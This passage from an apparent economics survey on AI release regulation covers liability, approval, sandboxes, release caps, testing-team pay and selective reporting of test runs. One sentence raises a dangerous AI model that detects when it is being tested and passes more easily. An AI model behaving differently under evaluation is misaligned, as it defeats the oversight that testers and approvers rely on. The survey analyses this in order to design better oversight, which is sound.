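If a developer had to pay for all the harm its system did, and agreed with society about the risk, its profit would equal society's net gain, so it would choose the right test group and make the right decision about release. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this fails when the developer is more optimistic than society about the risk. Suppose again that a system is worth $100 to each user. Society expects each user to cause $150 of harm to others, and the developer expects $60. After damages, the developer foresees a profit of $40 per user, so it releases the system to everyone, although society expects a net loss of $50 per user. The developer may later pay for all the harm, but only after it has happened.

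A liability cap causes the same problem even when the developer is not optimistic. Suppose both sides agree that there is a 15 per cent chance of $1,000 of harm per user, so the expected harm is again $150. If the developer can lose no more than its revenue of $100, it expects to pay only $15 and make a profit of $85.

The regulator, which is the approver here, could instead charge the developer in advance for expected harm, using its own estimate. With a correction for the developer's own share of the harm, this resolves the conflict over the second-period decision, but not over the size of the test. An optimistic developer overrates what the test will lead to, so it exposes more people than the planner would, even if it pays the full expected cost of every test user. If it values the chance to sell later at twice the planner's estimate, its Λ is 0.12 against the planner's 0.06, and it exposes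 36,000 people instead of 9,000.

To bring the test group down to 9,000, the regulator would have to add a surcharge that grows with the developer's optimism. In the example, the surcharge equals what society expects to lose from 18,000 test users. But only the developer knows how optimistic it is, and if asked, it does best to claim that it shares the regulator's fears. It then avoids the surcharge and tests on 36,000 people.

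A single tax rate for all developers gives them no reason to lie. But it has to suit the average developer, so it will be too low for the most optimistic and too high for the most cautious. A tax heavy enough to wipe out the developer's gains at any group size other than 9,000 would work, but it amounts to a limit on group size.

### Approval in two stages

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose regulating the size of the test group directly. In the first stage, the regulator either permits full release or limits the test group to the size the planner would choose, which is 9,000 in the example. In the second stage, it looks at the results and either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

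The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each wants a test group at least as large as the limit allows. Confident and doubtful developers both test on 9,000 people, and neither can gain by misreporting its beliefs because the limit doesn't depend on what developers report.

The regulator also doesn't need to promise in advance that it won't be too strict. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the developer pays for the tests, so it would give up if it expected endless demands for evidence. Here the first users cover their own costs, so fear of a later refusal doesn't stop the developer from testing now. Guerreiro and colleagues leave out the fixed costs of a test. If a limited release were expensive to set up and monitor, the regulator might again have to make that promise.

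The model's conclusions depend heavily on several other assumptions. The limit is only a maximum, so it cannot make a developer that is more worried than the regulator run a larger test. The right test size is also defined by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer paid for the harm and its optimism were justified, 36,000 would be the right size and a limit of 9,000 would cause under-testing. Finally, the model assumes that everyone sees the test results before the second-stage decision. In a real limited release, the company usually holds the usage records, and two-stage approval would be much less effective if the company could conceal a bad result.

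The advice has also changed between versions. In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues found approval insufficient and recommended compulsory testing combined with liability, which came close to the best outcome even when liability was capped. In 2026, they find liability insufficient and recommend approval. In the 2023 model, the developer shares society's beliefs but chooses how novel, and therefore how risky, its system will be. Approval alone could block a harmful release but would still leave the developer with a reason to build something too risky. In the 2026 model, the developer has already built its system and disagrees with society about the danger. Real AI companies choose what to build and may also be optimistic about the risks, so there is a case for using both liability and approval, though neither version proves that the combination works.

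In their later discussion, Guerreiro and colleagues take a similarly conditional view. They think liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides roughly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment. They find approval more attractive when the two sides disagree widely, when developers cannot pay for the worst outcomes, or when nobody can trace a harm to a particular model.

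### A sandbox whose limit moves

A developer often has information the regulator lacks. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) consider a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. A firm increases the technology's scale in steps it cannot reverse, just as a company cannot recall copies of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) after publishing them. Both the firm and the regulator learn as the scale grows, but the firm learns more, and the regulator doesn't know how much more. The firm is also more willing to take risks, perhaps because others bear part of the harm.

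Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm may be learning. They arrive at an adaptive sandbox, in which the firm may expand without extra tax up to a limit but not beyond it. The limit is where the regulator would stop if it ran the technology itself with only its own evidence. It moves outwards when that evidence is encouraging and inwards when it is not.

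The firm stays responsive to bad news because it isn't taxed inside the sandbox. Suppose the firm wants to continue if it is at least 70 per cent sure that the technology is safe, and the regulator would require 90 per cent. When the firm stops voluntarily, its confidence has fallen below 70 per cent, so the regulator would want to stop too. A tax might make the firm stop at 92 per cent, when both would otherwise prefer to continue, and a subsidy might keep it going at 60 per cent, when both would otherwise prefer to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo connect the danger of a subsidy with a legal scholar's complaint that financial regulators became cheerleaders for the firms in their sandboxes.

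The hard limit guards against "weak optimism". Suppose 60 of 100 technologies are safe and 40 are harmful. A firm that is only 60 per cent confident that a technology is safe would not expand it. Now suppose early use exposes 14 of the harmful technologies and the firms drop them. Of the remaining 86, 60 are safe, or about 70 per cent, so the firms expand them all, including the 26 that are harmful. The regulator would have stopped all 86. The limited learning from early use leads to a worse outcome than no learning would, because the lack of bad news reassures the firms just enough to expand.

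This pattern is plausible for AI if the worst harms are rare and sudden, because everyone would then see a quiet period at first whether the technology is safe or dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that without a hard limit, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad if the harm from a dangerous technology grows much faster with scale than the benefit of a safe one.

A limit set for the worst case also stops a firm with excellent private evidence of safety, because the regulator can't distinguish it from a firm that is only weakly optimistic. McClellan's fast track is designed to use such private confidence, but it works only if the regulator keeps its promises. The sandbox doesn't depend on such promises. If the firm stops early, the regulator infers that the firm has learnt something discouraging, and so doesn't want to encourage it to continue. If the firm reaches the limit, the regulator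 still can't rule out weak optimism, so it has no reason to relax the limit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's September 2024 draft of *Robust Technology Regulation* starts with a regulator that learns nothing, for which the best rule is a fixed entry fee and a fixed quota. The quota changes only if the regulator gathers its own evidence, so the regulator's expertise is valuable to firms as well as to the public. A regulator without the staff to interpret usage data would keep safe systems at the initial quota.

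Existing sandboxes share some of these features. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed one in 2015 that let firms try new financial products for six months before seeking wider approval. Sandboxes in other countries limit the number of customers or the size of deposits. Drug trials also expand to more patients only if earlier results are good enough. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite an estimate that British firms in the sandbox raised 15 per cent more capital. That is some evidence that sandboxes help new firms, but it doesn't measure the harm the limits prevented.

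### Learning by waiting

Some effects take time to appear however many people use a system. If a chatbot fosters emotional dependence over six months, a million users in the first week will not reveal it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from use at a larger scale, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. Learning by doing risks spreading a dangerous technology that nobody can take back, while learning by waiting delays the benefits if the technology is safe.

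Their rule caps the scale of release in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap using what it has learnt both ways. It might allow 10,000 users in the first month, 30,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third, or hold the cap at 30,000 if the second month brings worrying reports. A firm may expand more slowly than the cap allows. As in the sandbox, its reasons for doing so also serve the regulator, because holding back now keeps open the option of staying small if bad news arrives later. Among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, this is the only one that never gives the regulator a reason to depart from it.

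The name "speed limit" is slightly misleading because the cap, which rises over time, restricts how many users a firm has rather than how quickly it adds them. A firm that stayed at 10,000 users for two months could jump to 100,000 in the third. If sudden growth is itself dangerous, for example because staff cannot investigate so many reports at once, the regulator would also need to limit the size of each increase.

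Koh and Sanguanmoo add that time can reduce the danger as well as reveal it. Researchers may develop better safeguards, or legislators may pass laws that limit the damage. Their result still holds if a harmful technology has some chance of becoming safe while everyone waits. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### Should learning slow adoption down or speed it up?

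Economists who agree that society must learn about AI's harms have reached opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for gradual adoption. In their model, many sectors of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows more productive over time but may turn out to cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. After *t* years without a disaster, the odds that one is coming are multiplied by e^(−λt), which is less than 1, where λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if one is coming.

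A sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. Suppose the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 per cent, λ is 0.1, and a sector that has switched has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to go back. For simplicity, assume that a trapped sector always loses 400 and that switching always gains 3 a year. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 400 = 4 a year, so the sector should wait. After about three and a half years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous has fallen to 15 per cent and the expected loss to 3 a year, so the sector can switch. A sector that would lose 1,600 if trapped should wait nearly 19 years.

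Private firms bear only part of the damage, so they adopt the technology too early and sometimes in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a regulator who cannot set a separate tax for each sector might prohibit use in the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen. They also find that a faster-improving technology should often be adopted more slowly, because its potential for damage grows along with its productivity and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large gains still to come.

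Joshua Gans reaches a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In Guerreiro and colleagues' summary, learning about AI's social costs can justify faster adoption when adoption is reversible. According to Koh and Sanguanmoo, the difference is that learning in Gans's model takes place only if someone adopts the technology, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's it doesn't depend on anyone's decisions.

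If people learn only through use, the chance of disaster in the numerical example is still 20 per cent after three and a half years of waiting. The sector has forgone the gains and is no better placed to decide than it was at the start. Early use then has the added benefit of producing knowledge, and reversibility limits the expected losses from acquiring it. Reversibility matters in Acemoglu and Lensman's model too. If every sector could always switch back, the expected loss from being trapped would be zero, and each sector should switch to the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

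Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of use mostly for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses before a technology is fully rolled out. This seems reasonable for dangers that researchers can demonstrate in a laboratory, but less so for harms that depend on how millions of people behave. Even for those harms, Gans's argument supports wide early use only if a small group of users would reveal much less. When 9,000 users can reveal most of what matters, a limited release provides that knowledge without exposing the wider public.

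### Harms that a limited release can miss

Some harms appear only at scale. A few thousand people with a tool for writing political messages will not change an election, and a few traders with the same AI adviser will not cause a market crash. For such harms, κ is close to *N* in Guerreiro and colleagues' formula. If κ rises from 100,000 to the full 1,000,000 in the earlier example, with everything else unchanged, the planner's test group shrinks from 9,000 people to 900, and the chance of learning anything falls to 3 per cent. In the other 97 per cent of cases, the planner keeps its original fears and withholds the system.

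The planner in the model knows when a test has been uninformative, but a real approver may not. A trial with 900 users that finds no harm looks the same whether the system is safe or the harm appears only with more users. An approver who takes that result as evidence of safety will release a system that the planner would have held back. Before the trial begins, the approver should therefore ask which harms a group of that size could reveal.

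Attackers create a different problem because they can wait. A criminal who finds a way to misuse a system during a limited release may wait to use it until there are more potential victims and less supervision. If the developer admits only vetted partners, most criminals will not be in the test group anyway. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm during the test equals long-run harm on average. Attackers who wait violate that assumption because they make the harm measured in the test systematically too low, and adding more vetted users doesn't correct the error.

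Paying experts to attack the system, known as red-teaming, addresses this problem more directly because the experts have no reason to hide what they find. Guerreiro and colleagues mention it but leave it out of their model for simplicity. A slow release can still help against attackers if defenders use the extra time to repair weaknesses, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's case of a danger that shrinks with time. The approver should judge the delay by how many repairs the defenders make, because a lack of attacks during the trial is weak evidence that the system is safe.

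## Models of pay for teams that run tests

Inside a company, managers hire the testing team and decide how to pay it. The models of approval and limited release leave out pay, but it affects which dangers the team looks for and whether it reports them.

Suppose the team that runs the last tests before a launch earns a bonus *b* if the model launches and loses at most *r* if the launched model proves harmful. (The liability cap *r* includes any bonus the team has to hand back.) The team could run one more test, which has a 5 per cent chance of catching a danger that would otherwise do harm after launch. If the test finds nothing, the launch goes ahead. If it finds a danger, the company cancels the launch, and the team loses *b* but avoids losing *r*. The test therefore changes the team's expected pay by 0.05 × (*r* − *b*).

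If a system has a 5% chance of being dangerous, a team with a $50,000 launch bonus and a $20,000 cap on what it pays for harm loses $1,500 on average by running a free test. If the danger would do $10 million of harm, skipping the test costs society $500,000 on average. Any team whose cap is below its bonus has the same reason to avoid free tests. Even a cap above the bonus may not be enough, because some harm goes unnoticed or nobody traces it to the team. If the team expects to pay for only half of its harmful launches, the cap must be more than twice the bonus before a free test is worth running.

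The team loses less by finding faults that the company can repair. Suppose the company can fix 80 per cent of the dangers the test might find and launch soon afterwards. Finding a danger then costs the team $10,000 in lost bonus on average and saves it $20,000, so the free test raises its expected pay by $500. Teams with launch bonuses therefore have more reason to look for small faults than for faults that would end the project.

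Pay affects honesty in the same way. A team that already knows of a danger and keeps quiet collects $50,000 and loses at most $20,000, so it is at least $30,000 better off than if it had reported the danger and stopped the launch.

### Launch bonuses and shares of the value

*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that propose new product features and test them on real users. Each team knows more than the company about how good its feature is likely to be, and decides whether to test it. A feature launches only if its measured benefit exceeds a fixed threshold, and bad features sometimes exceed it by luck.

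After a launch, the team receives a bonus plus a share of the feature's long-run value. If that value is negative, the team pays its share of the loss, up to a liability cap. Testing is efficient if the team runs a test exactly when the expected value of the resulting launches is at least the test's combined cost to the team and the company.

Without a cap, the company can ensure that the team tests only when the total net gain is positive. It does this by paying no bonus and giving the team a share of the value equal to its share of the testing costs. If a test costs the team $10,000 and the company $90,000, the team gets 10 per cent of any net gain or loss and the company gets the rest.

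Capping a team's share of the damage from a launch can lead it to run tests that lose the company money. Suppose a team receives 10 per cent of a feature's value and bears 10 per cent of any damage and of the cost of testing. The feature has a 40 per cent chance of being worth $400,000 and a 60 per cent chance of doing $2 million of damage. It passes the test 80 per cent of the time if it is good and 5 per cent of the time if it is harmful. Launching the feature only if it passes is worth $68,000 on average, less than the $100,000 cost of the test. Without a cap, the team would expect to lose $3,200 and wouldn't test. If its share of the damage is capped at $20,000, it expects to gain $2,200, so it runs the test and the company expects to lose $34,200 after paying the team.

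This is over-testing, whereas the team in the opening example under-tested. Here a feature can't launch without a test, so each test is another chance of a bonus. In the opening example, the launch would go ahead without the extra test, so running it could only stop the launch. A company that makes a test compulsory removes the temptation to skip it, but may then get more submissions of poor products.

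Liu and colleagues find that the best contract depends on what the company already knows about the feature. If the feature's known default value is too low to justify a test, some contract always produces efficient testing, however low the cap, and often that contract is just a launch bonus. Suppose testing costs the team $10,000 and a feature that is barely worth testing launches 20 per cent of the time. A bonus of $50,000 makes the team just willing to test it. The team won't test a feature with a 10 per cent chance of launching, because the expected bonus is only $5,000.

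A company that doesn't know how likely a feature is to launch can overpay the team. If the team receives $50,000 on launch, a feature with an 80 per cent chance of launching earns it $40,000 on average, $30,000 more than its costs. Giving the team a share of the feature's value can cost the company even more. If that feature is worth $2 million, a 10 per cent share would pay the team $160,000 on average.

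If the default value is high enough to justify a test by itself, the cap matters much more. Liu and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- With a very low cap, no contract of this kind produces efficient testing. The only candidate has a bonus equal to the cap, so the team loses nothing overall from a seriously harmful launch.
- With a moderate cap, the company needs a bonus below the cap and a smaller share of the value. The smaller share leaves the team exposed to more of the possible losses. With a cap of $20,000, a team with a 10 per cent share stops paying once the loss exceeds $200,000, but a team with a 4 per cent share keeps paying until the loss reaches $500,000.
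- With a high cap, sharing the value is enough.

If the team bears only a small part of the testing costs, the company can keep nearly all the gains in the second and third cases. If the team bears a large part, the company may expect to lose money on some features even under the contract that produces efficient testing. If the company knows less about the range of possible values than this model assumes, it has to give up some worthwhile tests to protect itself from bad ones.

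A company's main AI model is probably a valuable default, because the company expects most versions to be profitable. But Liu and colleagues assume that the more harmful a feature is, the less likely it is to pass testing. A dangerous AI model that can detect when it is being tested could pass more easily than a mildly faulty one. Their measure of efficiency also counts only value to the company and the team, so harm to others matters only if the company has to pay for it.

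### Why the last tests are the hardest to motivate

A team that keeps finding nothing becomes less willing to search. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, study this problem for a team working on a project that may be impossible. The team's effort is hidden, and the team learns from failure only if it actually tried. The same reasoning applies to a team looking for a fault that may not exist.

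Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a certain fault. Each round of testing costs the team 1 and finds the fault half the time if it is there. Finding it is worth 12 to the company, which pays a bounty for a proven fault but cannot see whether the team ran a round. After one clean round, the chance of a fault falls to 33 per cent, and after two it falls to 20 per cent. The third round has only a 10 per cent chance of finding anything, so the team won't run it unless the bounty is at least 10.

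| Rounds before the deadline | Bounty needed | Chance of finding the fault | Company's net gain | Team's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 38% | 2.25 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 10 | 44% | 0.88 | 2.00 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 18 | 47% | −2.81 | 5.50 | 2.69 |

The company can't save money by starting with a low bounty and raising it. If it offered 4 in the first round and 6 in the second, the team would skip the first round. The fault would still be there to find, and the team would still put its chance at 50 per cent because it had learnt nothing. The company therefore has to offer the last round's bounty from the start. If people prefer to be paid sooner, the bounty has to rise a little over time.

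Three rounds of testing are best for the company and the team together, but the company does better with a deadline after two, so it under-tests. It would choose three if it could charge the team an entry fee of 2 to recover the team's gain. Halac and colleagues allow such fees and find that they prevent under-testing as long as the company knows how able the team is. If it doesn't, an able team can pretend to be less able to get better terms. The company makes this less attractive by setting an earlier deadline for teams that say they are less able. As a result, the less able team usually stops too soon, while the able team tests for the right length of time.

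Halac and colleagues show that penalties can serve the same purpose as bonuses. The company pays an advance and takes money back if the team has not succeeded by the deadline, as publishers do with authors who fail to deliver a book. The paper compares this to a clawback, a contract term that lets an employer recover pay after misconduct or a bad outcome. This rule would be odd for safety testers, because a team that worked hard on a safe model would have to repay its advance. Bounties and penalties of this kind also give the team a reason to present a harmless quirk as a serious fault, so someone else has to check its findings.

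### When a company asks for too many tests

Nearly all earlier models of hired experimenters predicted too little testing. Khalil, Lawarree and Rodivilov (2020), in *Learning from Failures*, give a reason why a company might deliberately order too much. In their model, a team first tests whether a project will be expensive and then carries it out for a payment based on the expected cost. Only the team knows how good its tests are.

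A run of clean results is strong evidence that the project will be cheap if the tests are good, but weak evidence if they are poor. A team with good tests can therefore pretend that its tests are poor and collect payment for a more expensive project than the one it expects. The company has to pay such a team extra to keep it honest.

More testing can reduce this extra payment. In an example from Khalil and colleagues, each unit of output costs either 0.5 or 5, with a 70 per cent chance of 5. In each round, good tests detect a high cost 35 per cent of the time and poor tests 20 per cent. After one clean round, the expected cost is about 0.2 higher with poor tests than with good ones. The gap grows to about 1.0 after six clean rounds, then shrinks to 0.8 after ten and 0.3 after fifteen, because enough clean rounds are convincing even when the tests are poor. Longer testing is also more likely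 to reveal a high cost, and then nobody can dispute the project's cost.

The company may order rounds of testing that are worth less than they cost, because it saves more on the team's pay than it spends on the tests. This could happen at an AI company if the team that tests a model also builds its safeguards, on a budget that depends on the test results. It is less likely if different people do the two jobs.

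Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov (2026) consider that split in *Rewarding success and failure*, a later paper that models hidden effort. They find that a company should hire a separate tester if its main worry is that the tester will not work hard. A team that does both jobs can gain twice from skipping tests, because it saves effort and can then claim a higher cost than it expects. If the main worry is what the team privately knows about the project, one team may be better, because the payment that keeps it honest can also motivate it to work. They give clinical trials as an example of the first case and a surgeon who diagnoses and then operates as an example of the second.

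Both worries apply to AI, and the model doesn't show which matters more. It also leaves out the possibility that a developer testing its own work wants it to pass.

### Findings that the team can hide

In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, Li (2026) asks whether a company should adjust a team's pay based on what the team reports. In the main model, the team tries to reach a success that everyone can verify, such as showing that a drug works. Along the way, the team may privately find proof that the project is promising.

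If the company could see the team's finding that a project is good, it would cut the success bonus, since a confident team needs less encouragement. Suppose each round of work costs the team 1 unit and succeeds half the time if the project is good. A team that thinks the chance of a good project is one in three needs a bonus of 6 units to break even, but a team that is certain needs only 2. If reporting the finding would cut the bonus from 6 to 2, the team will hide it. The team then gains 2 units on average from the next round, while an honest team would only cover its costs.

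To get an honest report, the company has to pay the team as much as it could earn by hiding the finding. The company can do this without asking for reports, by announcing in advance how the bonus will change over time. In Li's best contract, the bonus rises during a research stage, then drops to a level so low that only a team that has had good news will carry on. The finding therefore still affects how long the work continues, even if the team never reports it. Li points out that the US National Institutes of Health generally sets each year's grant amount at the outset and uses progress reports to decide whether to continue funding.

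In this model, the company would not benefit from requiring the team to prove its findings. The requirement would prevent the team from inventing good news, but the team could still conceal good news.

Safety findings are usually bad news, and Li's result for bad news is more hopeful. Under certain conditions, the company stops the project after bad news and the team has no reason to lie about it. This makes sense if the team earns nothing without a real success, because a team that knows success is unlikely has little reason to keep working.

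A launch bonus undermines that result because a team can hide a danger and still collect the bonus, as in the opening example. Li's argument therefore gives some support to basing pay on how a system performs after release, provided the company can measure this before it has to pay.

### Tests designed to pass

A team that chooses the test can influence the result without hiding anything. In *Moral Hazard in Experiment Design* (Bolton, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an investor pays an entrepreneur to test a new technology. The investor sees whether the technology passes but doesn't understand the test's design well enough to judge it. Neither knows more than the other about whether the technology works, but the entrepreneur enjoys working on it and wants to continue.

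Suppose the technology has a 20 per cent chance of working, would be worth 100 if it did, and costs 30 to develop and 2 to test. A good test passes 90 per cent of technologies that work and fails 90 per cent of those that don't. An investor who develops the technology only after a pass earns 8.2 on average. A weak test also passes 90 per cent of technologies that work but fails only half of the others. With the weak test, the investor loses 1.4 on average, because a technology that passes has only a 31 per cent chance of working, compared with 69 per cent for the good test.

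The entrepreneur prefers the weak test because it gives the project a 58 per cent chance of continuing instead of 26 per cent. An investor who expects this will refuse to pay for any test, even though a good one would be worth running. Bolton and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why young companies based on new science find it hard to raise money.

Giving the entrepreneur a larger stake in the company usually doesn't help. The stake pays out only if the project continues and succeeds, and the investor bears the loss if it continues and fails. A larger stake can help when a better test lowers both error rates. For example, a sharper camera makes it easier both to confirm a chemical reaction and to rule one out. An entrepreneur with a large enough stake will choose the sharper camera to avoid rejecting a technology that works.

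Bolton and colleagues propose that the investor pay the entrepreneur when a test fails. The payment should equal what continuing the project is worth to the entrepreneur, who then has no reason to prefer a pass. If continuing is worth 1, the payment costs the investor 0.74 on average and makes a gain of 8.2 possible. But if the payment is too small, the entrepreneur still chooses the weak test, and if it is too large, the entrepreneur designs a test that rejects technologies that work.

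An AI team could make similar choices, such as using questions close to those the model saw in training or giving people too little time to attack the model. A tester who hopes for repeat business may be tempted in the same way, which is also a concern with auditors' fees. Bolton and colleagues suggest that an independent organisation could check the design of a test. That organisation would need to understand the technology better than the investor does.

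### Shortcuts and neglected work

Companies often pay for progress before a project is finished. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) models a team that can secretly choose between a safe way of working and a faster one that is more likely to cause a breakdown that ends the project.

Paying a team for progress rewards it for taking unsafe shortcuts. Suppose a shortcut adds 2 units of progress a week and raises the weekly chance of a breakdown by 4 percentage points. If the company pays 5 per unit, the team gains 10 a week from the shortcut, so only a penalty of at least 250 for a breakdown would deter it. If the company pays 2 per unit, a penalty of 100 is enough. A company whose staff cannot lose more than 100 therefore has to pay them no more than 2 per unit if it wants them to work safely.

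The best contract in the model changes as the project advances. Early on, the company lets the team take risks and doesn't punish breakdowns, because there is little to lose and much work left. Close to completion, it starts penalizing breakdowns and cuts the reward for progress. The team works less hard immediately after the change, which the company accepts in exchange for more caution.

AI developers could reasonably follow the second part of this advice by paying less for speed as a launch approaches. The first part is riskier for them. In the model, an early breakdown harms only the project, but an accident with an AI system in training could hurt people outside the company. The model also assumes that everyone sees a breakdown when it happens, but a shortcut in safety testing may do no visible damage until long after launch.

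Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when an employer can measure only some of a job's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. Suppose a tester can spend an hour either on a standard test or on looking for failures that nobody has thought of. If the company pays $50 for each standard test and nothing for the other work, the tester has a reason to spend the whole week on standard tests, even if the search would be worth more. The company may do better to pay a fixed salary and let the tester decide how to divide the time. It could also give the two tasks to different people and pay per test only for the standard tests.

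Bolton and colleagues apply this argument to tests that can't reduce both kinds of error at once. They suggest that the investor may do best by giving the entrepreneur no stake in success and rewarding proof of failure. The entrepreneur will then design a test that catches more bad technologies but also rejects more good ones. That may be the right choice for an AI system if releasing a dangerous model is much worse than delaying a safe one.

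### Choosing the terms

A company that wants to keep its launch bonus can put more of the team's money at risk. If it can recover only the $50,000 bonus after a harmful launch, *r* equals *b* and the extra test in the opening example is worth nothing to the team, so any effort the test required would deter the team from running it. If the company also holds back $50,000 of ordinary salary until it is clear that the model has done no harm, *r* rises to $100,000 and the test is worth $2,500. But if only half of all harms come to light before the salary is due, the team's expected loss from a harmful launch falls back to $50,000 and the incentive disappears.

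In the main model of Bonatti and colleagues, paying the team as the work proceeds has the same effect as making a single payment at the end, because the team can save and borrow. Deferred pay helps with safety only if the company learns something in the meantime and adjusts the payment accordingly. Staff equity can work this way, although its value also rises with a successful launch.

Large penalties have drawbacks too. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of doing harm, and the team would lose $2 million if it did. The expected loss of $100,000 exceeds the $50,000 bonus, so the team would prefer not to launch, however useful the model might be. If the penalty applies only to dangers the team knew about, the team can avoid it by not looking for them.

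The company could instead pay the team $50,000 whether the model launches or a proven danger stops it. With the original cap of $20,000, the extra test raises the team's expected pay by $1,000. The team has no financial reason to hide a danger, but it also has little reason to work hard, apart from professional pride and the amount it could still lose. Delays don't reduce its pay, so it may test more than necessary.

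| Contract term | Error it can reduce | Error it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Launch bonus | Giving up on promising products before testing them | Skipping tests that could stop a launch, hiding dangers, or submitting poor products in the hope of a lucky pass |
| Deadline | Putting off work, or testing without end | Stopping while another round is still worth its cost |
| Milestone pay | Slow progress due to hidden lack of effort | Risky shortcuts, tests designed to pass, and neglect of work that nobody measures |
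| Deferred pay | Ignoring harms that appear some time after launch | Excessive caution if too much is at stake; little effect on harms that appear after the payment |
| Clawback | Launching despite signs of danger | Blocking useful launches if the penalty is very large, or avoiding knowledge if it covers only known dangers |
| Pay independent of launch | Hiding dangers or choosing weak tests to protect a bonus | Low effort, or over-testing by a team that doesn't bear the cost of delay |

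## Models of what the approver should see and who should report to whom

A company can reward or punish a testing team only for what it can observe. Ideally an approver would know which tests the team ran, how hard it tried, what all the results were, and what happened after release. Approvers make different mistakes depending on which of these they don't know.

| Hidden from the approver | Likely mistake |
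|---|---|
| Which tests the team ran | The team chooses tests the system is likely to pass, and the approver releases too early. An approver may also order tests that someone has already done |
| How hard the team tried | A short search looks like a thorough one, so testing stops too soon |
| Some of the results | The team reports the clean runs and drops the failures, so the approver thinks the system is safer than it is |
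| What happened after release | Nobody learns whether the approval threshold was right, so a bad threshold stays in place |

### Showing only the clean run

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. A dangerous model passes a certain test half the time, and a safe model always passes. If a team tests each model once, 50 dangerous models and all 900 safe ones pass, so a single pass, honestly reported, lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent.

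Now suppose the team can run the test three times and show the approver only a clean run. A dangerous model fails all three runs one time in eight, so about 88 of the 100 dangerous models produce a clean run to show. The probability that the model is dangerous falls only to 8.9 per cent. If the team had reported all three runs and all were clean, it would have fallen to 1.4 per cent. With ten attempts and only a clean run shown, the probability would stay at almost 10 per cent, so the result would give the approver almost no information.

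An approver who takes the selected run at face value underestimates the danger. If releasing a dangerous model does 200 units of harm, the approver expects 10.5 units of harm from a release, but the true expected harm is 17.7. An approver who suspects selective reporting will discount every clean result, including those from teams that ran one test and reported it truthfully, because those teams can't prove that there were no other runs.

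Registering tests in advance is part of proving that a team hasn't reported its results selectively. Before the first run, the team writes down which tests it will do, how many times it will run them and what will count as a failure. It also needs a run log, an automatic record of every run, because a team could register one run, do three and report the best. The log isn't enough without the register, because it might contain thousands of runs and the team could decide afterwards that the failures were only practice.

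The approver also needs a rule for broken tests. In the example, a single failure proves that the model is dangerous, but real tests also fail because of software faults or badly worded questions. If the team can throw out a failed run by calling it a glitch, it can still report selectively. The register should therefore specify in advance who may exclude a run and on what grounds.

Neither record makes a weak test stronger. If a dangerous model passes a poorly designed test 90 per cent of the time, one fully registered and logged clean result leaves the probability of danger at 9.1 per cent. That is slightly higher than the probability left by the best of three runs of the good test. A log also can't show the ideas a team never tried, and it misses any runs on a copy of the model kept elsewhere. To capture those runs, the computing system has to create the log automatically wherever the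 model runs. Each entry should identify the exact version of the model, since a clean result on last month's version may not apply to the current one.

### Why close observation can backfire

The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that when pay can depend on anything the employer observes, more information about hidden effort never hurts the employer. Researchers later found exceptions when contracts can't cover everything the employer observes.

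*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with little information usually approves what a well-informed subordinate recommends, because any other choice could be worse, so the subordinate has real authority. If the superior investigates and finds a better option, she overrules the recommendation and the subordinate's work is wasted. Subordinates who expect this put less effort into gathering information.

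Suppose a team has found a fault in a model and is looking for the best repair. The approver values its own favourite repair at 100 and the team's favourite at 80 on average. The team has a 90 per cent chance of finding its favourite if nobody will overrule it. That chance falls in proportion to the approver's chance of investigating successfully.

| Chance that the approver finds its own favourite | Chance that the team finds its favourite | Average value to the approver |
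|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 72 |
| 20% | 72% | 66 |
| 50% | 45% | 68 |
| 80% | 18% | 83 |

A little oversight is worse than none here, even before counting the approver's time, because it reduces the team's effort. If that effort had stayed the same, a 20 per cent chance of successful investigation would have raised the value to 78. The approver does best either to leave the team alone or to become expert enough to need very little from the team.

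Aghion and Tirole make an exception for cases where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes. In those cases, more checking makes people behave better. Skipping a required test or deleting a failed run is misconduct of this kind. Looking for failures that nobody has thought of is closer to the repair example, because the approver wants initiative and can't specify the right action beforehand. An approver could therefore check required tests closely and interfere less with the open-ended search.

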